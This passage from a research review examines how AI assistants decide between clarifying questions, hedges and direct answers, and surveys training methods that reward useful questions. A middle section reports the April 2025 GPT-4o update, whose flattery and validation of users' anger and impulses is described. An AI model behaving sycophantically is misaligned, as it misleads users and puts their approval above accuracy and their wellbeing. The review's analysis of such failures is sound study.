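Shaikh and colleagues turned these logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening prompts from WildChat. They trained a small model to forecast, from the prompt alone, what the user would do after the assistant's reply. If the forecast was a correction or a request for clarification, the assistant was supposed to ask a clarifying question. If it was a follow-up, the assistant was supposed to ask a follow-up question first, and otherwise it was supposed to ask nothing. The tested models, including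 GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, behaved correctly on 96% of the prompts that called for no question and on only 2% of the others.

The test is stricter than it should be. One prompt that supposedly needs a clarifying question is "What causes tailbone pain?", but most people would want an answer before being asked about their own case. The researchers kept only prompts for which the forecast had come true, but a user who asks for clarification after an answer may still have been glad to get the answer first.

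Shaikh and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question. With this help, its overall accuracy was 54%, while unaided models averaged 23%. The forecasting model identified when to ask, which Qwen had failed to do when prompted. The comparison somewhat favours the forecasting model, because the same forecasting method, though trained on separate conversations, also determined which replies counted as correct.

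### Instructions spread over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harm a premature answer does when the missing information arrives later. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. One problem gives the rate at which a boy makes snowballs, the rate at which they melt and the number he needs, and asks how long he will take. In the split version, a simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and reveals at most one further piece per turn.

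Fifteen models received instructions piece by piece in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They scored 39% lower on average than when they received the original instruction all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 92 to 71 out of 100 on maths and from 93 to 46 on database queries. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the way the instructions were reworded when they were split explains little of the drop.

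Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from luck. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but their success varied greatly from run to run. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

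A further test with GPT-4o shows that earlier turns can lower its score even after the user restates the full instruction. It scored 59 on four of the tasks when the instruction arrived in pieces, and 77 when the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. When the same list was the first message of a new conversation, it scored 91. GPT-4o had the same information in the last two cases, so the 14-point difference must come from what was already in the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models propose full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on those answers.

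A clarifying question therefore obtains a missing fact and also keeps a wrong answer out of the conversation. Laban and colleagues didn't test this second benefit directly by making models ask first. Their simulated user also revealed the pieces whether or not the model asked, so questions brought no extra information. Real users may never mention a detail unless asked, which is one reason the researchers expect a larger drop in real conversations.

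In preliminary runs, the models often asked about specific missing information. This conflicts with VagueBench less than it seems to. Models may ask more readily when a direct answer is plainly impossible, as with a maths problem that has no numbers in it, than when they can still say something useful, as with a question about Japanese food in Palo Alto.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the document is partly a description and partly a target for training. It therefore shows which behaviour the company is trying to produce, but not what the models actually do.

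In the October 2025 version, the assistant is supposed to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Unless the consequences are too serious or the task is too unclear, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what information would help. In one example, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume Rochester, New York, list the colleges and invite a correction. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. In another example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The assistant should ask about the tone and any shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use.

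The approved reply about Rochester would count as a failure to ask on VagueBench. An assistant that followed OpenAI's policy perfectly would therefore rarely ask questions, at least when it could make a reasonable attempt at an answer. The policy doesn't justify every direct answer, though, because some vague queries are more like the Valentine's card example than the colleges one. It also requires the assistant to state an important assumption, and VagueBench doesn't record how often GPT-5.4 did so.

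When facts are uncertain, OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used the same order, without the "no answer" outcome, to test reward models.

Ranking the outcomes doesn't by itself determine when a model should hedge. Suppose again that a plain right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer 0.2 and a plain wrong answer 0. If abstaining scores 0.4, the best policy is to abstain when the chance of being right is below a third, hedge between a third and a half, and answer plainly above that. If abstaining scores 0.5, hedging is never the best choice, even though the ranking is the same. A developer who trains on such a ranking still has to decide how far apart the scores should be.

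OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. The assistant should normally use phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages. These phrases sound more natural, but they make calibration harder to check because they don't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. This is a rare public statement by a developer that users' reactions led it to remove expressions of doubt. But the update also made the model less declarative, and OpenAI gives no figures showing whether useful caveats disappeared along with the unnecessary ones.

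Two days later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 as a model that needs "less back and forth". In ChatGPT it can show a plan before it starts work, so the user can correct it midway. The plan can partly replace a clarifying question without making the user wait for one, but the user has to notice the wrong assumption.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented case of user feedback changing an assistant's behaviour is about agreeing with users rather than asking them questions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

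OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

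A hypothetical example illustrates how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and the thumbs data score agreement two points above a correction. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, agreement scores higher once the thumbs data have more than a third of the weight. Raising that weight from 30% to 40% would switch training from reducing agreement to increasing it, even though neither signal had changed.

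Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update because of the positive signals from users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

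This is stronger evidence about cause than a survey of finished models, because the developer changed the rewards and saw the behaviour change. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and the rollback reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

The episode is also evidence against the idea that reward training always produces sycophancy, since by this account the main reward had been limiting it. OpenAI does not report whether the new signal affected clarifying questions or hedges. It might have, because users can press thumbs-down on a question before seeing the better answer it would lead to, but nobody has published figures on this.

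### Closing offers and questions

Assistants may also ask too much at the end of a reply, where many people will have seen them offer to do something more or ask about the user's plans. A closing question or offer is useful if the user's response could change the answer they have just received. In the Rochester example, the closing invitation to name a different Rochester is useful because it reveals an assumption that may be wrong. When a user has asked whether it's OK to celebrate Independence Day, their response to "Do you have anything special planned?" wouldn't change the answer.

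That second question comes from a reply that OpenAI presents as good behaviour in the Model Spec. Other approved replies in the Spec end with "What's your take on it?" and "Is that what you were going for?" Any model trained on examples like these would learn to end with a question, whether or not the developer wanted longer conversations.

Scoring one reply at a time could encourage the same habit. A clarifying question scores lower than a direct answer because it delays the benefit to the user. A question added to the end of a complete answer avoids this penalty, and may raise the score slightly if raters find it friendly. The same training could therefore make useful questions rarer and unnecessary ones more common.

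OpenAI acknowledged one version of the habit on 16 March 2026, when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In its note on the update, OpenAI didn't explain where the phrases came from or how common they were.

There is little public evidence that companies train their assistants to keep people talking, though teasers raise that suspicion. When OpenAI tests a new model on a small group of users, it looks at their usage patterns as well as their ratings, so a model that prolonged conversations might look better at that stage. But the company doesn't say that it rewards longer conversations during training, and its decision to cut the teasers suggests that it isn't trying to prolong them.

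Measurements are scarce too. VagueBench counts an answer with a closing question as an answer, so it can't show how often assistants end that way. Shaikh and colleagues found that users asked about 16 times as many follow-ups as the models did in WildChat and Bing Chat, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did in MultiWOZ. Some of that gap is expected, because they count requests such as "Can you make it longer?" as follow-ups, and an assistant has little reason to make those. Their labels have no category for closing offers, but the models in those logs, now several generations old, clearly weren't asking users one question after another.

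### Several causes, one behaviour

A low asking rate could arise because raters disliked questions, the example answers contained few of them, the developer's policy favored attempting an answer, or the model couldn't tell which requests were incomplete. Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting another possibility, that models tend to follow instructions even without instruction training, probably because the web contains so much instructional text. In that case, the habit of answering without asking would begin in pretraining, before any rater or reward model was involved.

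The choice of which model to release can also affect how often a deployed assistant asks questions. Suppose a developer trains several candidates with rewards that neither encourage nor discourage questions, and the candidates happen to differ in how often they ask. If test users dislike interruptions and the developer releases the candidate they rate highest, that model will ask less often than the average candidate, even though users' preferences were never used as a training reward.

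These causes call for different remedies. A developer could rewrite a policy or add questions to the example answers without changing the reward, and a launch test could include conversations in which the first reply ought to be a question. If the reward is responsible, these fixes may not last, because later training would make the model ask fewer questions again. Training copies of one model that differ only in how the reward scores questions would show whether the reward is responsible.

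## How people respond to hedges and questions

Raters' mild dislike of hedges and clarifying questions can do harm only if these replies are useful to the people who receive them. Researchers have tested this by giving people hedged answers or clarifying questions and recording what they do next. Hedges make people more careful, which improves their decisions if they can check the answer. People mostly like well-chosen questions, but they check an answer less after the assistant has asked them a question.

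### Relying on an answer or looking it up

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game about little-known capital cities. An assistant called Marvin answered each question, and participants chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later. In the first experiment, 25 paid participants saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's", and could not win points. About 90% relied on Marvin after a confident opening, and about as many after a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge, about 90% chose to look the answer up. People thus took a plain statement as a sign of certainty, so a model that only drops its hedges will sound certain.

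Three further experiments each ran for 50 rounds with 25 new participants, full answers and feedback. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. Relying on Marvin therefore raised their expected score only when the answer was more likely right than wrong. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin gave a total score of zero.

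In the first of these, confident answers were always right and hedged answers always wrong, and participants' accuracy averaged 97%. In the second, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Accuracy averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% in the last 30, even though the wording had become reliable. In the third, Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on. Accuracy started lower than in the second, at 66%, but recovered to 98%, so the needless hedges did less lasting harm than the confident errors.

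Real models' hedges are much less informative than Marvin's. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of language models, confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. Under Marvin's scoring, someone who relied on every answer would gain an average of 0.06 points per confident answer and lose 0.36 per hedged one. Looking up the hedged answers would still improve the score, but mainly by avoiding losses. Checking also took no effort in the game because participants only had to say that they would look the answer up. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised the averages.

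### Hedges help people who can check

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues paid 404 US crowdworkers to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

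| Group | Participants' answers that were correct | Agreement with the AI's answer | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | – | – |
| AI without hedges | 64% | 81% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 78% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 75% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nine points over unhedged answers but made people less inclined to use the system. Training a model on ratings of that inclination would therefore discourage the type of hedge that helped most. Impersonal hedges didn't make people less inclined to use the system, but their effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The group without AI was the most accurate, partly because 93% of its answers drew on participants' own web searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

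Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether the answer was right and could help only by making people more careful. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the system was right. At those rates, random hedging raises overall accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions, and for them the system would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that raters are right to dislike indiscriminate hedging by an accurate model.

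A hedge is less useful to someone who can't check the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 paid participants read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

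Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". For the explanations they later selected because the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

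Some ways of marking uncertainty may lead people to check answers less. In a large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking it on relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they felt the markings were a substitute for checking. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that with long responses, users with little time still have to decide which uncertain parts matter.

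### Raters and assertive text

Raters also have to spot errors, and confident wording makes this harder. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, rated overall quality and rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves.

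The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters may therefore mark down hedged text partly for errors that aren't there, not only because hedged answers are more often wrong.

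Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues caution that better texts may simply sound more assertive. The cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings, but this is weak evidence against well-placed hedges. The models were instructed to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if they didn't know the topic, and this raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so raters had good reason to dislike some of the texts.

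In a separate test on 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did. Declining to help with a product description is different from admitting ignorance of a fact, but if raters treat the two alike, their scores will favour an invented answer over "I don't know", especially if they don't notice that it's invented.

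### Questions before the answer

Studies of clarifying questions mostly measure whether people like them. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues recruited people with health questions of their own. In the first of four studies at Google, eight of ten interviewees preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One compared being asked questions to talking to a doctor.

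In the largest study, 130 people used both an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one developed to ask questions. The share of first replies that included a clarifying question was 8% for the ordinary version and 88% for the other. People found the question-asking version more helpful and better suited to their situation. When they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which they would choose next time. The question-asking version also had a different screen layout, which showed its best answer so far beside the questions, so users didn't have to wait for an answer. This may explain part of the preference.

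Users can also overlook questions. In another of the Google studies, the assistant placed its questions inconsistently within long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One participant explained, "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about." Questions placed this way give users more to read, and the assistant still lacks the missing information.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 paid participants everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions before each answer. Those participants were somewhat more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7), felt better understood, and afterwards asked for fewer changes based on personal taste. Only 17% agreed that answering the questions took extra effort.

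But people who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reading the answer, 55 seconds on average compared with 81 in the other group. Two of the three answers that each participant saw broke a stated requirement. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a lock themselves, then recommended one that suited their choice but would arrive after the deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about and 43% when it didn't.

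People who had answered questions accepted more of the correct answers too, 76% compared with 61%, so some of their trust was justified. Zheng and colleagues used their replies to tailor the answers, while the other group got options chosen at random. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of getting a better-fitting answer. In ordinary use, people who answer a question usually get a better-fitting answer as well.

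Questions are less welcome when they are irrelevant. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) asked 32 paid participants to use two tools to define criteria for judging essays. One tool asked clarifying questions until a criterion seemed specific enough, while the other suggested criteria at every step. Twelve preferred the tool that asked questions, 16 preferred the one that suggested criteria at every step, and four had no preference. The order mattered more than the tool, since 20 of the 28 with a preference chose whichever they had used second.

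Participants rated the two tools almost identically for effort. One said that a question led them to criteria they hadn't thought of. Another complained that the tool kept returning to a point that "wasn't something I was interested in at all". Asking more questions didn't reliably make the criteria more precise. By Holter and colleagues' measure, a participant's next answer left the criterion open to more interpretations about as often as to fewer.

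### What raters can and can't judge

Raters may have good reasons to mark down a question, because answering takes time and the question may be needless or ask for something private. For example, the health assistant asked one user about recent infections, surgeries or injuries. Participants in that study had agreed to discuss a health problem and used anonymous accounts, but someone using a personal account might not want to answer. Needless hedges also have drawbacks, since they send people to check answers that were already right, and some end up with wrong ones.

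However, a rater who sees a single reply can see a question's drawbacks but has to imagine its benefits, so scoring one reply at a time can discourage asking. This applies even to raters who are having the conversation themselves, such as the workers who produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They mildly preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, but they chose before seeing how the conversation would continue after either reply. The participants in the studies above gave their opinions after receiving an answer, and most either liked the questions or were neutral.

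The difference could arise because raters undervalue questions when they don't see how the conversation continues, but the questions differed too. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write three candidates for each question and kept the one that two researchers rated highest, while the questions in HH-RLHF may often have been unnecessary. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving two groups of raters the same questions and showing only one group the rest of the conversation.

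When people rate whole conversations, as in the user study of CollabLLM (a training method covered in the next section), they can take the later answer into account, but their ratings still don't show whether that answer is sound. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with an assistant whose flawed answers they were more likely to accept. A reward based on satisfaction would credit the assistant's questions for making the answer fit the user better, without counting the errors that users missed. Checking the final answer against the user's requirements would avoid this problem when such a check is possible.

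The people in these studies also differ from everyday users. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers judged texts they would never use. The paid participants in the trivia, medical and shopping experiments had agreed to finish problems set by the researchers, so they probably minded questions less than a user in a hurry would. It is harder to guess how everyday users' response to hedges would differ, since someone with a real medical worry might check more carefully than a crowdworker, and someone idly curious might not check at all. The people in the Google studies had real health questions, but they too were taking part in a study.

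*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes research on a panel of clarifying questions in Bing's live search results. Users clicked on some of the seven question templates more than others, but a click doesn't show that the question improved the search. Users could also ignore the panel and read the results, so their clicks can't show how they would react to an assistant that asked a question instead of answering.

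## Experiments that reward a question for its effect on the final answer

If scoring one reply at a time discourages questions, scoring a question after the user has answered it should encourage the useful ones. Several research groups have trained models this way. The models usually gave better final answers, and some asked questions far more often, though they weren't always good at telling which requests called for one. In one experiment, reinforcement learning made models worse at asking a second question even though the reward clearly favoured it. Almost all the evidence comes from conversations with simulated users.

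### Rating a question once the user has answered it

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed that raters answer any clarifying question and read the model's next reply before judging. They tried this with simulated users instead of human raters.

Their data were short factual questions that people had typed into Google, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has. That could mean the men's team or the women's. Human annotators had listed the accepted answers to each question, and the researchers created one simulated user for each answer. They scored the model's possible replies as follows:

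1. If the reply is a clarifying question, each simulated user responds to it, and a model then gives that user a final answer.
2. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
3. A direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies straight away.
4. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

In the Louisville example, giving the men's total satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5. Asking "Men's or women's?" scores 1 if the model can then give either total correctly. If it can give only the men's total correctly, asking also scores 0.5, and the tie goes to the direct answer. A question therefore beats a direct answer only when the model can use the user's reply.

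Zhang, Knox and Choi first fine-tuned three base models on example questions written by GPT-4, then applied DPO. In one comparison, every version chose among the same candidate questions and only the labels differed. One set of labels came from Starling, an open reward model trained on over 3.8 million ordinary single-turn preferences, and another came from the simulated outcomes. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 means a system gave every wanted answer and no others.

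| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, outcome labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, fine-tuning only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers, outcome labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Outcome labels beat single-turn labels by four to six points on all three models. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on single replies is poor at picking out useful questions. But these versions always asked a question, so the comparison is only between questions and doesn't show that single-turn labels favour answering over asking.

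The versions that could either ask a question or answer directly come closer to testing that. Training on outcomes raised their asking rate from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't train these versions on Starling's labels, so the results don't show whether single-turn scoring lowers the rate.

The extra questions were only loosely related to ambiguity. The Llama 2 version's decisions to ask or answer matched annotators' ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. A separate model trained to decide when to ask reached 59.0%, but using its decisions made the final answers slightly worse. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that their model asks when it can use the response, which isn't always when a person would call the request ambiguous.

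Hints from the simulated users may also explain part of the gain. Always asking raised Llama 2's F1 from 25 to 38 even on questions with a single accepted answer, where there was presumably little to clarify. Each simulated user was given the intended answer. The researchers counted a response as a failure if it contained that answer, but a response could still narrow the answer down, for example by naming the right decade. Someone who types a factual question into Google usually can't give such hints.

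### Questions that make a good answer more likely

Andukuri and colleagues had earlier trained a model on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Their method, STaR-GATE, uses three models. A Questioner (Mistral 7B) receives an everyday request and asks the user about it. A Roleplayer (the larger Mixtral 8x7B) plays a user with a particular background and tastes. An Oracle (GPT-4) receives a description of that user and writes the kind of answer they would want.

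For each pairing of a request and a user, the Questioner held ten conversations of up to three questions. The researchers then scored each conversation by how probable it made the Oracle's answer:

score = log P(Oracle's answer | request, conversation)

The researchers computed this probability with the original, untrained Questioner. For example, if the user is vegetarian, the Oracle writes a vegetarian recipe, and a conversation that reveals the user's diet makes that recipe more probable. They kept the best of the ten conversations, fine-tuned the Questioner on its questions, and repeated the process with the improved model.

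After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of requests. Better questions seem to account for only a small part of this improvement, most of which depended on the model learning to use what the user had said. When the original model wrote final answers from the trained model's conversations, they beat its usual answers at most 57% of the time, and this advantage disappeared after a third round.

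The Questioner learned this by also training on its own final answers. Without them, its win rate fell with each round because it kept asking instead of answering. Training on the Oracle's answers instead didn't help, because they contained details about the user that had never come up in the conversation, and the Questioner learned to invent such details.

STaR-GATE shows that a reward based on the final answer can improve conversations in which the model has to ask questions, but not whether a model can learn when to ask, because the researchers set the number of questions, splitting conversations evenly among one, two and three.

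### Scoring a reply by simulated later turns

The same idea can apply to any reply, whether or not it is a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what might follow. After the model has written it, a simulated user responds, the model replies again, and so on for two further turns. They do this three times for each reply and average the scores of the resulting conversations:

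score of a conversation = task score − length penalty + interactivity

The task score is based on similarity to a target article for writing, passing tests for code, and a correct solution for maths. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives the code at once but also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. A judge that rated the helpfulness of each reply preferred the first. Both replies scored zero on the task alone, since the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained none. When two later turns were included, the question scored much higher, because the user's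 response led to correct code.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. The trained model solved 33 of 200 hard maths problems, compared with 25 for the prompted model and 22 for the original. Its code passed the tests 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the prompted model and 9% for the original. The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains. In absolute terms, the gains over the prompted model were two to four points.

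Under Wu and colleagues' instructions for judging the interactivity term, an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets top marks, so part of the reward is for asking, whether or not it helps. However, on the writing task they also trained a version on the same three terms without simulating any later turns. It did worse than the versions trained with simulated later turns, so the interactivity term can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

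The trained model asked for clarification more often on a new task, but it was hardly more selective. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. The original model asked on 16% of the ambiguous questions and 10% of the clear ones. After training on code, it asked on 53% and 28%, so both rates roughly tripled. GPT-4o asked on only 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones.

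### CollabLLM with real users

Wu and colleagues also paid 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Participants first made notes on what they wanted, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the result.

Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model, and they took 10.4% less time to finish. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document nine or ten out of ten, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another liked that CollabLLM raised things they hadn't thought of.

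The prompted model is the more informative comparison because it asked questions too. People took 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model, which often asked needless questions and sometimes repeated them. One participant said CollabLLM also asked for information they had already given. But the results suggest that training improved the questions, because the prompted model would have done just as well if the benefit came only from asking more of them.

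The study gives weaker evidence on whether people want to be asked questions. The instructions told participants to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once, so there was always something for a question to find out. The rating scale also mentioned useful follow-up questions as a sign of a good assistant. Participants had to exchange eight messages, so a question didn't delay them the way it might delay someone using an assistant at work. None of them used the version trained without later turns, so the study can't show that they liked the assistant because it looked ahead.

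### Putting a price on each question

A reward that covers the whole conversation needs to include a penalty for asking questions. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, point out that a model could otherwise keep asking forever, since each response makes a correct final answer more likely. One remedy they describe is to multiply the quality of the final answer by γⁿ, where n is the number of questions and γ is a number below 1.

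Suppose γ is 0.9 and the model's answer would be worth 0.6 with no questions, 0.8 after one and 0.85 after two. The rewards are then 0.6, 0.72 and about 0.69, so the model should ask once and stop.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, made the cost adjustable. Their reward is:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

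Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The assistant can guess what the user meant, ask, or give an answer that covers several readings. Suppose one reading is 85% likely, and covering the other would take ten extra words. Ignoring the words that every answer needs, guessing scores 85 on average. With penalties of α = 2 per question and β = 0.1 per word, asking scores 98 and covering both readings scores 99. With α = 20 and β = 5, asking scores 80 and covering both scores 50, so the assistant should guess.

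Berant and colleagues put both costs in the prompt and varied them during training. One copy of Gemma 2 9B played the assistant and another played the user, who knew which reading of the user's question was intended. The assistant could ask at most one question per conversation. For each combination of costs, the researchers looked for the strategy with the highest average reward across all readings of the user's question, then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that used it. They averaged across readings so that a lucky guess about one user's meaning wouldn't look like a good strategy.

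On ambiguous and clear questions from the same Google data, the trained model asked 54.8% of the time when asking carried no penalty, 42.7% at a penalty of 2 and 18.3% at a penalty of 20. It also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Stating a penalty in the prompt wasn't enough for models without this training. As the stated penalty rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 24% to 50%, though the newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 34% to 22%.

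This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the reward can control how often a model asks questions, because a single trained model asked three times as often under one penalty for asking as under another.

The model was better at making about the right number of requests than at choosing when to make them. On questions about financial documents, it asked in 43% of ambiguous cases and 21% of clear ones, close to the 43% and 16% that would have been best in hindsight. But when the penalty rose from 0 to 20 on the Google questions, the model made the right change in only 45% of the cases where the best strategy changed.

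### Other ways to reward asking

ACT (Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on preference pairs that contrast asking with answering. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes ACT's data as including turns that need no question, so training also covers cases where answering is better. Mukherjee and colleagues object that ACT and STaR-GATE both use the reward only to pick the better conversation or reply, and ignore how much better it was. Their method fine-tunes on simulated conversations, weighting each in proportion to its reward, and they report large gains over both.

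Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) reward questions more directly in *When and What to Ask*. They take problems with known answers and either remove important details or insert false claims that the user states confidently. A list records what is missing or wrong. Before the last turn, the model earns 1 point for a question that covers everything on the list and 0.8 for one that covers part of it. It loses 0.8 for a question about anything else and 2 for answering too early. On the last turn, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and asking yet another question loses 2.

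Zhao and colleagues report more accurate answers and better-targeted questions after training with this reward. But a model can earn nearly as much for a good question as for a right answer, so the results don't show whether rewarding the answer alone would have been enough. The reward applies to requests with something missing or wrong, and by itself gives a model no practice at answering complete requests straight away.

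| Study | What earns reward | Who plays the user | What limits over-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Users getting the answer they wanted | A model given that answer | Direct answers win ties |
| Andukuri and colleagues (STaR-GATE) | Making a good answer more probable | A model given a persona | Researchers set the number of questions |
| Wu and colleagues (CollabLLM) | Task success and interactivity over later turns | A model given a goal | Penalty for long conversations |
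| Berant and colleagues | Accuracy of the final answer | A model given the intended reading | Adjustable cost per question |
| Chen and colleagues (ACT) | The better choice between asking and answering | A model | Some turns need no question |
| Zhao and colleagues | Questions about listed gaps, and a right answer | The model that also grades | Penalties for irrelevant questions and for never answering |

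### When the reward favours a second question and training loses it

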